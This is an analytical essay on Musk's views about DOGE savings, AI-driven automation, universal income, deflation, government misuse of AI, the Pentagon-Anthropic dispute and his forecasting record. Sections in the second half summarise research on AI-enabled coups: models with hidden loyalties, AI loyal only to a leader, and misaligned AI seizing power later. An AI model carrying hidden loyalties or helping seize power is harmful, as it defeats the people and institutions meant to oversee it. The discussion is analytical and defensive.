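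The federal workforce shrank by about 9% in 2025, or some 270,000 people, partly because of DOGE. If each worker cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, that saves about $40 billion a year, or about half a percent of federal spending. This is probably the largest lasting effect on the budget.

The cuts also cost money. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that supports the civil service and opposed the cuts, estimated $135 billion in 2025 for paid leave, rehiring and lost work. Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee counted $21.7 billion, mostly pay for people who had agreed to resign and were no longer working. Both had reasons to favor high estimates, and estimates of lost productivity are especially rough. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its employees by May 2025, including many auditors, who typically bring in several times what they cost.

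Total spending has kept rising, from $6,735 billion in fiscal 2024 to $7,010 billion in 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), and to about $7.4 trillion in 2026. The total is a crude measure of savings, because growth in pensions, health care and interest would hide a saving of $40 billion, though it would not so easily hide $200 billion a year. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) quoted a White House spokesman who said the administration was "slashing waste, fraud, and abuse", but noted that the debt ratio had worsened since Trump returned to office.

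DOGE mostly looked for savings in the wrong part of the budget. Musk told Patel that most fraud is in programmes such as Medicare, Medicaid and disability benefits, and official estimates of improper payments support him. DOGE mainly cut staff, contracts and grants, which are funded from the quarter of the budget that Congress approves each year. Even there, cancelling a contract doesn't reduce the deficit if the agency spends the money on something else. When Congress voted to take back funds in July 2025, it made only about $9 billion of the cuts permanent.

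Musk blamed the poor results on fraudsters who invent touching stories to keep their payments. He said they claim "You're killing baby pandas" when no pandas are dying. Mowshowitz objects that this treats everyone who complained as a fraudster, and that Musk never mentioned PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. The administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, and Musk boasted of feeding the aid agency USAID, which had accounted for less than 1% of federal spending, "into the wood chipper". A study in The Lancet that July projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts to USAID continued. The model's estimate could be far off, but clinics closed and patients lost treatment.

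## Jobs, incomes and prices when machines do the work

Musk expects machines that do people's work to produce the growth that rescues the budget. He told Patel that companies consisting only of AI and robots "will vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop". That is plausible only once machines can do every task a company needs. In late 2026 American employers were adding few jobs and workers' share of national income was at its lowest in decades, yet unemployment was only 4%. On other occasions Musk has also forecast falling prices, which would offset most of the benefit of growth for the debt.

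### The spreadsheet argument

In Patel's transcript, Musk recalls that "computer" used to be a job, and that skyscrapers full of people did calculations a laptop can now do with a spreadsheet. He argues that a spreadsheet would be much worse if people calculated some of its cells, and concludes that using AI to make human companies more productive is "simply a short-term thing".

Musk is right about speed. Suppose a computer fills a spreadsheet cell in a millionth of a second and a person takes ten seconds. The computer can fill 10,000 cells in a hundredth of a second, but if a person has to fill one of them, the sheet takes about a thousand times as long. If machines instantly do 90% of the work in a process and people do the rest at their old pace, the process runs at most ten times as fast. Automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times, so the closer a company is to full automation,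 the more speed it gains by removing the last person.

But if machines can't do the last task, a company without people can't finish the job. The person who does that task becomes more valuable, because everything the machines produce depends on it. Some of these tasks stay with people because the law requires it, as when a licensed engineer has to approve a bridge design. Others do because machines make mistakes. A spreadsheet adds up correctly every time, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the half-day research tasks they receive, so somebody has to catch the failures.

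### Why Tesla might hire more people

Musk also said that Tesla would "increase our headcount" as it put Optimus to work, because its output would grow even faster. This can happen when robots do only part of the work. If they did 20% of it and Tesla made 50% more cars and robots, it would need 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many people. If robots did 90%, output would have to grow more than tenfold before Tesla needed extra staff.

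Whether automation adds jobs in an industry depends on how much more people buy when its products get cheaper. The economist James Bessen found that machines eliminated 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. Once people had plenty of cloth, further automation cut jobs.

Musk's two statements are compatible if they describe different periods. Tesla could hire for some years while its robots are limited. But if companies without people outperform all others, Tesla will eventually have to lay off its workers or lose to a rival that has none.

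Even then, people might find some work. If chips and robots were scarce, their owners would use them for the most profitable tasks and leave the rest to people. But no employer would knowingly pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, and a $20,000 robot that ran nonstop for three years would cost less than a dollar an hour before power and repairs. Full automation could therefore leave people employed but very badly paid.

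### Optional work and federal cheques

Musk said little in the interview about how people would earn a living, but he has discussed it elsewhere. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum on 19 November 2025, he predicted that in perhaps 10 or 20 years "work will be optional", like growing vegetables you could buy instead (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). He also guessed there that money would eventually "stop being relevant" (Fortune, 2025). At Davos in January 2026, he called AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all" (Fortune, 2026).

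In April, Musk called in a post on X for a "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" to deal with unemployment caused by AI (quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, 2026). He added that there would be no inflation, because output would grow far more than the money supply.

At the White House on 29 September, Musk again used the example of human calculators. When he promised everyone better medical care than he gets now, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). Musk answered that "Jobs have always changed" and that nobody wants to go back to calculating bank interest by hand. In February he had used the same example to explain why companies that employ people would lose. His reassurance doesn't hold if machines can do everything, because the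 people who lost those calculating jobs could move to work that machines couldn't do.

### The price of a universal high income

Musk has not said how much he would pay. One reasonable level for a "high" income is average pay. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives average earnings of $38.10 an hour and an average week of 34.4 hours in November, which comes to about $68,000 a year. Paying that to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $18.4 trillion a year, about two and a half times all federal spending. The table compares this with a smaller and a larger payment, taking today's GDP as $32 trillion and ignoring inflation.

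| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of today's output | If output doubled | If output grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| $68,000 | $18.4 trillion | 57% | 29% | 6% |
| $150,000 | $40.5 trillion | 127% | 63% | 13% |

Today's economy doesn't produce enough to pay everyone $150,000. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal said Musk's plan would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. He is roughly right at today's output, but in an economy ten times as large, giving everyone average pay would take a smaller share of output than the US now spends on health care and pensions.

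If federal revenue stayed at about 17.5% of GDP, output would have to be 3.3 times as large for that revenue to cover the $68,000 payment, and nothing would be left for other federal spending. Reaching that output would take 12 or 13 years at 10% real growth, or about 67 years at the 1.8% that CBO expects. If the payment rose with output so that recipients kept up with everyone else, it would stay at 57% of GDP.

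These totals overstate the cost while most people have jobs, because many would pay their cheque back in tax. If few people earned wages, the money would have to come mostly from the machines' owners. The investor Vinod Khosla made this point in July, after Musk told The Economist that money would be irrelevant by 2036. Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He has warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggles.

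The cheques need not cause inflation if taxes pay for them, since taxes move money without creating any. If the Federal Reserve created the $18.4 trillion instead, the money supply of about $23 trillion would grow by some 80% in a year, and output would have to grow about as fast to keep prices steady. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, who has long argued for a basic income, calls Musk's forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

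### Falling prices and fixed debts

On Nikhil Kamath's podcast on 30 November 2025, Musk said that AI and robots would probably cause "significant deflation", a general fall in prices. He guessed that output would outgrow the money supply within three years, and that interest rates would then go to zero and the debt would become "a smaller problem" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*).

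His reasoning follows a standard identity:

$$M \times V = P \times Y$$

$M$ is the amount of money, $V$ is how often people spend each dollar in a year, $P$ is the price level and $Y$ is output. If $V$ stays the same while money grows by 4% and output by 10%, prices fall by about 5.5%.

Falling prices make existing debts heavier, because the borrower still owes the same number of dollars and each dollar buys more. After five years of 5.5% deflation, a borrower repaying $100,000 would give up about a third more in goods. Debts grew heavier this way in the Great Depression, when American prices fell by about a quarter. The economist Irving Fisher argued that people sold what they owned to pay their debts, which pushed prices down further and made the remaining debts heavier. The deflation Musk predicts would be milder in one respect, because it would come from plentiful goods rather than a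 collapse in spending. American prices also fell during much of the late nineteenth century while the economy grew fast, though farmers with mortgages still suffered.

The ratio of national debt to GDP depends on GDP in dollars, which is $P \times Y$. In the example, this grows by only 4%, the same as the money supply, however productive the robots are. That is slightly less than the 4.3% CBO forecasts for 2027. So even with 10% real growth, debt would rise by about 1.8 points of GDP in a year at CBO's interest rate and primary deficit, compared with 1.5 points in CBO's forecast.

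If the government paid no interest on any of its debt, the ratio in this example would fall by about 1.6 points a year. But the borrowing that comes with an AI boom could keep interest rates above zero.

The Federal Reserve would also try to prevent deflation, since it aims for 2% inflation and can create money. Musk told Kamath that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, but his complaint to Patel that the government "just prints more money" is closer to the truth. If the Federal Reserve met its target while real growth reached 10%, GDP in dollars would grow by about 12% a year and could quickly outgrow the debt. Musk's hope for the debt is therefore more likely to come true if his forecast of falling prices is wrong. Pringle notes that the economists who agree with Musk mostly expect AI to slow price rises, not reverse them.

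A year into Musk's three-year forecast, prices are still rising. Inflation was 3.7% in late 2026, and economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

### Jobs and pay in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, so hiring may still have been normal that month. But revisions also lowered the figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, which makes a real slowdown more likely.

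Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November even though the economy lost jobs, because people left the labour force. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration can cause that without AI. The largest losses in November were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, which is not where one would expect chatbots to replace workers first. Factories and construction firms added 21,000 jobs between them, and investment in AI contributed to the factories' gains.

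Signs of AI's effect are clearer among young workers in exposed jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones, while older colleagues kept their jobs. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption across the whole labour market in October 2025, but these young workers are a small part of it, so both findings can be true. Employers attributed more than 27,000 job cuts to AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but they lay off about 5 million people in an ordinary quarter.

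Productivity growth has not broken from its recent trend either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, slightly below the average growth rate since 2022. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a faster annual rate for the quarter alone, but quarterly rates are volatile, and the rate in manufacturing, where robots would matter most, was only 0.3%. With a shrinking labour force, double-digit economic growth would require productivity to rise about five times as fast as it did over the past year.

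The fall in workers' share of income fits Musk's forecast better. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929. (Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) gives the measure as GDP, which counts spending instead of income.) On a measure that covers businesses and includes the self-employed, workers received 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

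Most of that decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalisation and weaker unions as causes along with automation. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, if chipmakers and other suppliers to the AI boom earn unusually large profits. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November, less than prices did.

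### What people expect, and what jobs data can show

Most Americans share Musk's view that AI will replace workers, though they may not share his optimism about it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Economists expect slower change than Musk does. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to assume rapid progress in AI. They still expected economic growth of only about 3.5% a year by the late 2040s, and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 61.8% now to about 55% by 2050.

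The jobs data show that machines have not yet replaced most workers, but they are weak evidence about whether machines will. If AI can do nine of the ten tasks in a job, the employer may still need a person for the tenth. Employment could therefore stay high until shortly before it collapsed, or stay high because AI never learned the last task. Pay in occupations exposed to AI might show the effect of AI earlier, because employers can hold down wages before they cut staff. The most direct evidence for Musk's forecast would be a company with no employees taking customers from rivals that have them.

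## Government as the main danger from AI

Musk would like the federal government to send everyone cheques if machines did most of the work. Yet he told Patel, "I think maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government." This worry is reasonable because AI could let a government watch and police its people without needing many officials or soldiers to cooperate. But AI could give the head of a company the same power, and Musk gave no evidence that companies would behave better. Eighteen days after the interview came out, a defence official confirmed that xAI would let the military use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose.

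### Corporations and the monopoly on violence

Musk raised the subject himself, saying that a very oppressive state might stamp out progress in AI and robotics. Patel replied that such a state might also be a customer. He said governments will use Grok and Optimus, and asked what companies should refuse to let them do.

In Patel's transcript, Musk answers that government is "just a corporation in the limit", the biggest one, with a monopoly on violence. He argues that anyone who distrusts corporations should distrust government more. He adds that "Corporations have better morality than the government", and that a government could use AI and robots to suppress its population. Cheeky Pint's transcript has the same wording.

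Musk's best point is that governments have a monopoly on violence. They can imprison people, whereas a company can sack or overcharge them. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think this is too high, but even much lower estimates far exceed the number of people killed by any company. Rummel also found that dictatorships did nearly all the killing, which supports Musk's remedy of limiting what governments can do.

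His claim about morality is weaker, because companies have rarely had armies to misuse. One that did, the East India Company, conquered much of India for profit. In the early nineteenth century it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. It had earlier kept collecting land tax during the Bengal famine of 1770, in which at least a million people died. If government is dangerous because it is large and armed, a company with enough robots would be dangerous for the same reason, and the public couldn't vote out its leaders as they can a government's.

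### Should Grok refuse an order?

Patel asked whether Grok should be able to refuse something the military wanted, and Musk never said. When Patel asked how Musk would prevent governments from misusing his products, Musk said the answer was to limit government's powers, as the US Constitution is meant to do.

Patel suggested that Musk's companies could write down what governments may not do with Optimus or Grok. Musk replied that if politicians pass a law and can enforce it, "then it's hard to not do that law." He said the best protection is for the executive, legislature and courts to check each other.

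That is true of laws, but Patel asked about contracts, and companies usually choose whether to sell to the military and on what terms. The law that comes closest to compelling them is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers'. It is far from clear that the act could force a company to remove limits from an AI model.

Musk has also shown that he can refuse. In 2022 he turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

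Patel's last point was that the limits might have to come from Musk, because the government already depends on SpaceX. Musk asked, "You think I'll be the boss of the government?" He then promised to do his best to ensure that anything within his control turns out well for humanity. Musk wants courts and legislatures to restrain officials, however good their intentions, but he offered no restraint on himself beyond this promise, which nobody can enforce.

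His answers also conflict. Companies should set limits of their own if they are more moral than governments, but which side is more moral doesn't matter much if elected lawmakers should set the limits.

One way to answer Patel's question is to treat an AI like a soldier. American soldiers have to obey lawful orders, but a court martial can punish them for carrying out plainly illegal ones. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions too, especially when they work for a government. This would help with an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but less with tasks that look innocent. A request to match names to addresses, for example, may not show whether the list is for a mailing or for arrests.

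### Scientists under the Nazis and the Soviets

Earlier in the interview, Musk had said more about what people do under a bad government. He told Patel that scientists trapped under the Nazis or the Soviets didn't necessarily share the regime's beliefs. His example was the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was put on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons.

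The Gestapo arrested von Braun in March 1944, partly over remarks of this kind, but it released him after about two weeks, and no court sentenced him to death. He had joined the Nazi party in 1937 and the SS in 1940. Concentration camp prisoners built his V-2 missiles, and more prisoners probably died building them than people died in the attacks. Patel was also wrong to call Werner Heisenberg, his counterexample, "an enthusiastic Nazi". Heisenberg worked on Germany's nuclear programme, but he never joined the party, and an SS newspaper attacked him in 1937 as a "white Jew".

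Musk is right that scientists can serve a government without sharing its beliefs, but this makes an oppressive government more dangerous, because it needs only their work. If an engineer who can't leave will build whatever the state wants, a company that can't leave probably will too. Mowshowitz remarks that such regimes largely let physicists care only about getting the rockets up, as long as the people in charge decided where they came down. An AI that was rigorous about physics and let its owner choose the targets would suit those regimes just as well.

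Obedient AI scientists would also be more dependable than human ones, because a government wouldn't have to worry about them having second thoughts. Andrei Sakharov had them after helping to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He campaigned against nuclear tests and for civil rights until the state exiled him to Gorky in 1980.

### How a few people could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, studies this danger. Its summary says that even dictators now rely on other people, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse to carry out orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many of them moved slowly or ignored orders to drag lawmakers out. Parliament voted against martial law within hours.

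Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could make a coup easier if it surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that an army or agency would wrongly believe it controlled the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves.

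*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to such a coup. Musk's remedy would help much more with some routes than others.

| Route to power | People it needs today | Would limited government prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Officers and soldiers | Partly, if the law kept any one person from commanding most of the military's AI |
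| Privately built armed force | Engineers, factory workers and recruits | No, because the government would have to be strong enough to inspect and disarm the builder |
| Elected leader dismantles the checks on power | Civil servants and police | Yes, if courts and legislature act early enough |

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. Musk, who belongs to the third group, warned about government, which covers the first two. The precautions Davidson and colleagues recommend include having the military buy AI from several suppliers and having auditors check models for hidden loyalties. Their argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet staged a coup this way.

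It also shows that a small government is not necessarily a limited one. A government that replaced its staff with AI would be smaller, as DOGE wanted, but would have fewer people able to refuse or report an illegal order.

### Is a company the smaller danger?

Some writers want more public control over AI because they fear companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government should take charge of building superintelligence. He reasoned that the military has a chain of command and the Constitution's checks have lasted more than two centuries, whereas the head of an AI company might answer to almost nobody. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more broadly in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to control it, since a weak state can't protect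 people from other powerful groups.

Musk's companies are a good test of this argument. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's review described their combined reach as "One person, every bottleneck" and concluded that Musk wants sole control of civilisation. The interview doesn't establish that he does, but he could end up with that kind of power without planning to, and he has already threatened to use some of it. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, he said SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

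For now, the government has more power over SpaceX than SpaceX has over the government. It licenses the company's launches and satellites, and it could seize the rockets in an emergency. A million armed robots that obeyed only their maker would change that, but Tesla is nowhere near building them. In the next few years, a company acting alone is less dangerous than the government. The danger is much greater when a company works with a government that wants its products, as Musk's companies already do.

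### If AI takes over anyway

Mowshowitz says that fearing government most "does not make sense in the same world" as expecting AI to take over. If Musk is right that nobody will control AI far more intelligent than people, governments won't control it either.

The two beliefs are compatible if they concern different periods. A government could use obedient AI against its people for years before any AI could disobey. Musk hinted at this when he told Collison that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. In that case, government would be the earliest danger but not necessarily the biggest. Police states have usually fallen. One with an AI police force might last far longer, but an AI that had taken control might never give it up.

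A coup carried out with AI could also make it easy for misaligned AI to take power later. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and would have few people left to keep it in check. This is a good reason to worry about both dangers, whether the coup is led by a president or a chief executive.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

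Three weeks after the interview, the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic gave some support to Musk's warning. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record justifying these steps as "slim".

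The judge in that case, Rita Lin, had already ruled for Anthropic in March. Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* quotes her as saying that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. In August she permanently blocked the designation. MeriTalk reports that she ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law. According to Fortune (2026), she found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance".

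In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which rests on a different law. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work.

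Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute supports Musk's view that a government will use its power against a company that resists it. It also partly supports his faith in courts. Lin struck down the broadest measures, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems. The case doesn't show that the Pentagon meant to spy on Americans or let weapons choose their own targets, because Lin ruled only on how the government punished Anthropic.

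The Pentagon also has a serious argument that the military, not Silicon Valley executives, should make such decisions. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier could secretly alter a model resembles Davidson and colleagues' worry about hidden loyalties. Limits that both sides had agreed to in writing and could test would be less of a threat than limits only the company knew about.

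### The terms xAI accepted

xAI agreed to what Anthropic refused. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published two weeks after the interview, a source identifies it as the company that had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. xAI was also the only leading AI developer to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. A defence official confirmed the deal on classified systems a few days later, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

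Claude was then the only model available in those systems, and officials admitted it would be very hard to replace. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power, which shrank once a competitor accepted the Pentagon's terms. DW reported that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with seven companies, including SpaceX, for its classified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports officials' announcement on 31 August that Grok was joining the department's general AI service, which is open to 3 million military and civilian staff.

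*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. They cover July 2025 Pentagon deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. An amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section called "System Oversight", but censors blacked out all of it. The released parts of xAI's and Google's contracts have no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their classified network agreements, which may include one.

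In draft papers from the same release, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract contained no such term.

Musk could defend xAI's terms by repeating what he told Patel, that Congress and the courts should set the limits. The terms are harder to reconcile with his claim that companies have better morality, because xAI added no known limits of its own. One contract can't show how xAI would respond to an order it thought was illegal, though "all lawful use" excludes illegal orders, at least on paper.

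Written limits also work only if the company can tell when the military breaks them. Axios' sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's use of Claude to know if that happened.

### Targeting in the Iran war

An AI supplier may know little about how a military uses its tools. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" among other things, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Biddle. A strike on the first day killed about 120 children at a school. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part, he said he didn't know.

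Fox News reported that the military says people make the final decisions. How much control that gives them depends on how long they have to decide. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven AI system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. But planners choose many targets before a war starts, so the real time may have been much longer.

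The war is evidence that AI lets a government use force faster, and that the companies supplying the AI may not be able to restrain the government. It is weaker evidence for Musk's particular fear, because the government was attacking a foreign country, not suppressing its own people. The school strike is not proof that AI picked the wrong building, because press reports cited by Newsweek also blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

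### Watching a whole population

China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is much closer to what Musk described. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people as suspicious. According to leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019), the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps for what they called education and training.

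This supports Musk's claim that governments can use such technology for repression. Repression still required many people, though, with Xinjiang advertising around 100,000 security jobs in about a year. China also had few checks on its police before it had the technology, so its example can't show what AI would do in a country with independent courts.

AI could remove much of the need for surveillance staff. Suppose a government wanted to read 7,500 words a day written by or about each of 270 million American adults. This would take about 17 million people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. An AI model would have to process around 2.7 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a typical price for a cheap model, that would cost $270,000 a day, or about $100 million a year, though collecting the text would be harder than reading it.

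Some of that collection is already legal. American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying commercial data about Americans, and agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant for information anyone can buy. Amodei cited these purchases as a reason for his limit on surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware. A contract that allows "all lawful use" could therefore let the government legally profile almost everyone. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Musk recommends this kind of limit on government.

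## How far Musk's deadlines can be trusted

Musk's machines usually arrive later than he predicts, and their arrival partly determines how soon governments or companies could misuse AI and robots. He says he chooses deadlines he has an even chance of meeting, but by three counts of his record, he meets between 11% and 35% of them. His prediction that space will be the cheapest place for AI by February 2029 probably has about a 5% chance of coming true. If the prediction is late rather than wrong, a delay typical of his projects would move it to 2032 or 2033.

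### An even chance

In Cheeky Pint's transcript, Musk says he sets "the most aggressive deadline I can think of" with a 50% chance of being met, so he expects to be late half the time. He thinks work expands to fill the schedule, so a team given five years will take five years.

Musk was talking about deadlines for his own companies, but he has applied the same rule to his predictions. Greenberg and Travis M.'s *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* quotes a 2024 post in which he said half of his predictions would be late and half early.

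A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 50% likely happen half the time, and things they call 90% likely happen nine times in ten. One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If only 16% of the predictions come true, someone who said 16% each time would score 0.14, and someone who was 90% sure of each would score 0.68. Musk's 50% rule is therefore too optimistic, but people who repeat his dates as near-certainties do much worse.

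### Three counts of his record

| Count | Predictions with a known outcome | On time |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | About 325 | 35% |
| Greenberg and Travis M. | 43 | 16% |
| MuskOmeter | 73 | 11% |

The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from 15 years and found 602 business goals with deadlines. According to NDTV, he met 19% of them on time and was late or failed on 35%. Another 33% were impossible to verify and 13% were not yet due. Excluding those last two groups, he met 35% on time, which is the figure in the table.

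Greenberg and Travis M. looked for predictions by searching X and Google and by asking an AI research tool. They left out trivial predictions and any that Musk could easily make come true, which may explain why their rate is lower. They acknowledge that journalists may report his misses more often than his successes, which would make the misses easier to find.

MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026) is the weakest of the three, since it is a satirical site that takes suggestions from readers. It scores Musk's accuracy at 24% because it awards half a point for each prediction that comes true late.

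If Musk really had a 50% chance of being right each time, his chance of getting seven or fewer out of 43 predictions right would be about 1 in 220,000. Many of the predictions concern the same few products, so they aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but bad luck is still a poor explanation for his record.

His record has also got worse. The Times found that he met nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 and fewer than half of those he set in 2020. FlowingData (2026) notes that he now makes more promises, but the number he achieves each year has changed little in the past five years.

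SpaceX has a better record than Musk's other companies if goals met up to a year late are counted as met. According to The Daily Beast, SpaceX completed 32% of its roughly 150 goals within a year of the target date, while 19% came more than a year late or not at all. Counting only those two groups, its success rate is 63%. But an extra year makes it very easy to meet a launch date set for the next month, and helps much less with a deadline for a new kind of rocket.

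Other people miss deadlines too. NASA's Space Launch System was supposed to be ready by the end of 2016 and first flew in November 2022. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent AI forecasts and marked four as missed. Only one of the four was Musk's, and the others came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

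### Twelve dated forecasts

The next table covers well-known forecasts by Musk about self-driving, rockets, Optimus and AI, all with clear deadlines and outcomes that are fairly easy to check. Forecasts often become well known because they failed, so the table is better evidence of how long Musk's delays last than of how often they happen.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
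| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across the US | End of 2017 | An owner did it in December 2025, supervising the car | 8 years |
| April 2019 | Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | June 2025, with an employee in the car | 4.5 years |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | January 2026 | 7 months |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Not yet | 11 months so far |
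| 2016 | Uncrewed mission to Mars | 2018 | Not yet | Nearly 8 years so far |
| September 2019 | Starship reaches orbit | March 2020 | September 2026 | 6.5 years |
| April 2024 | SpaceX catches a Starship booster | End of 2024 | October 2024 | On time |
| August 2021 | Optimus prototype | End of 2022 | September 2022 | On time |
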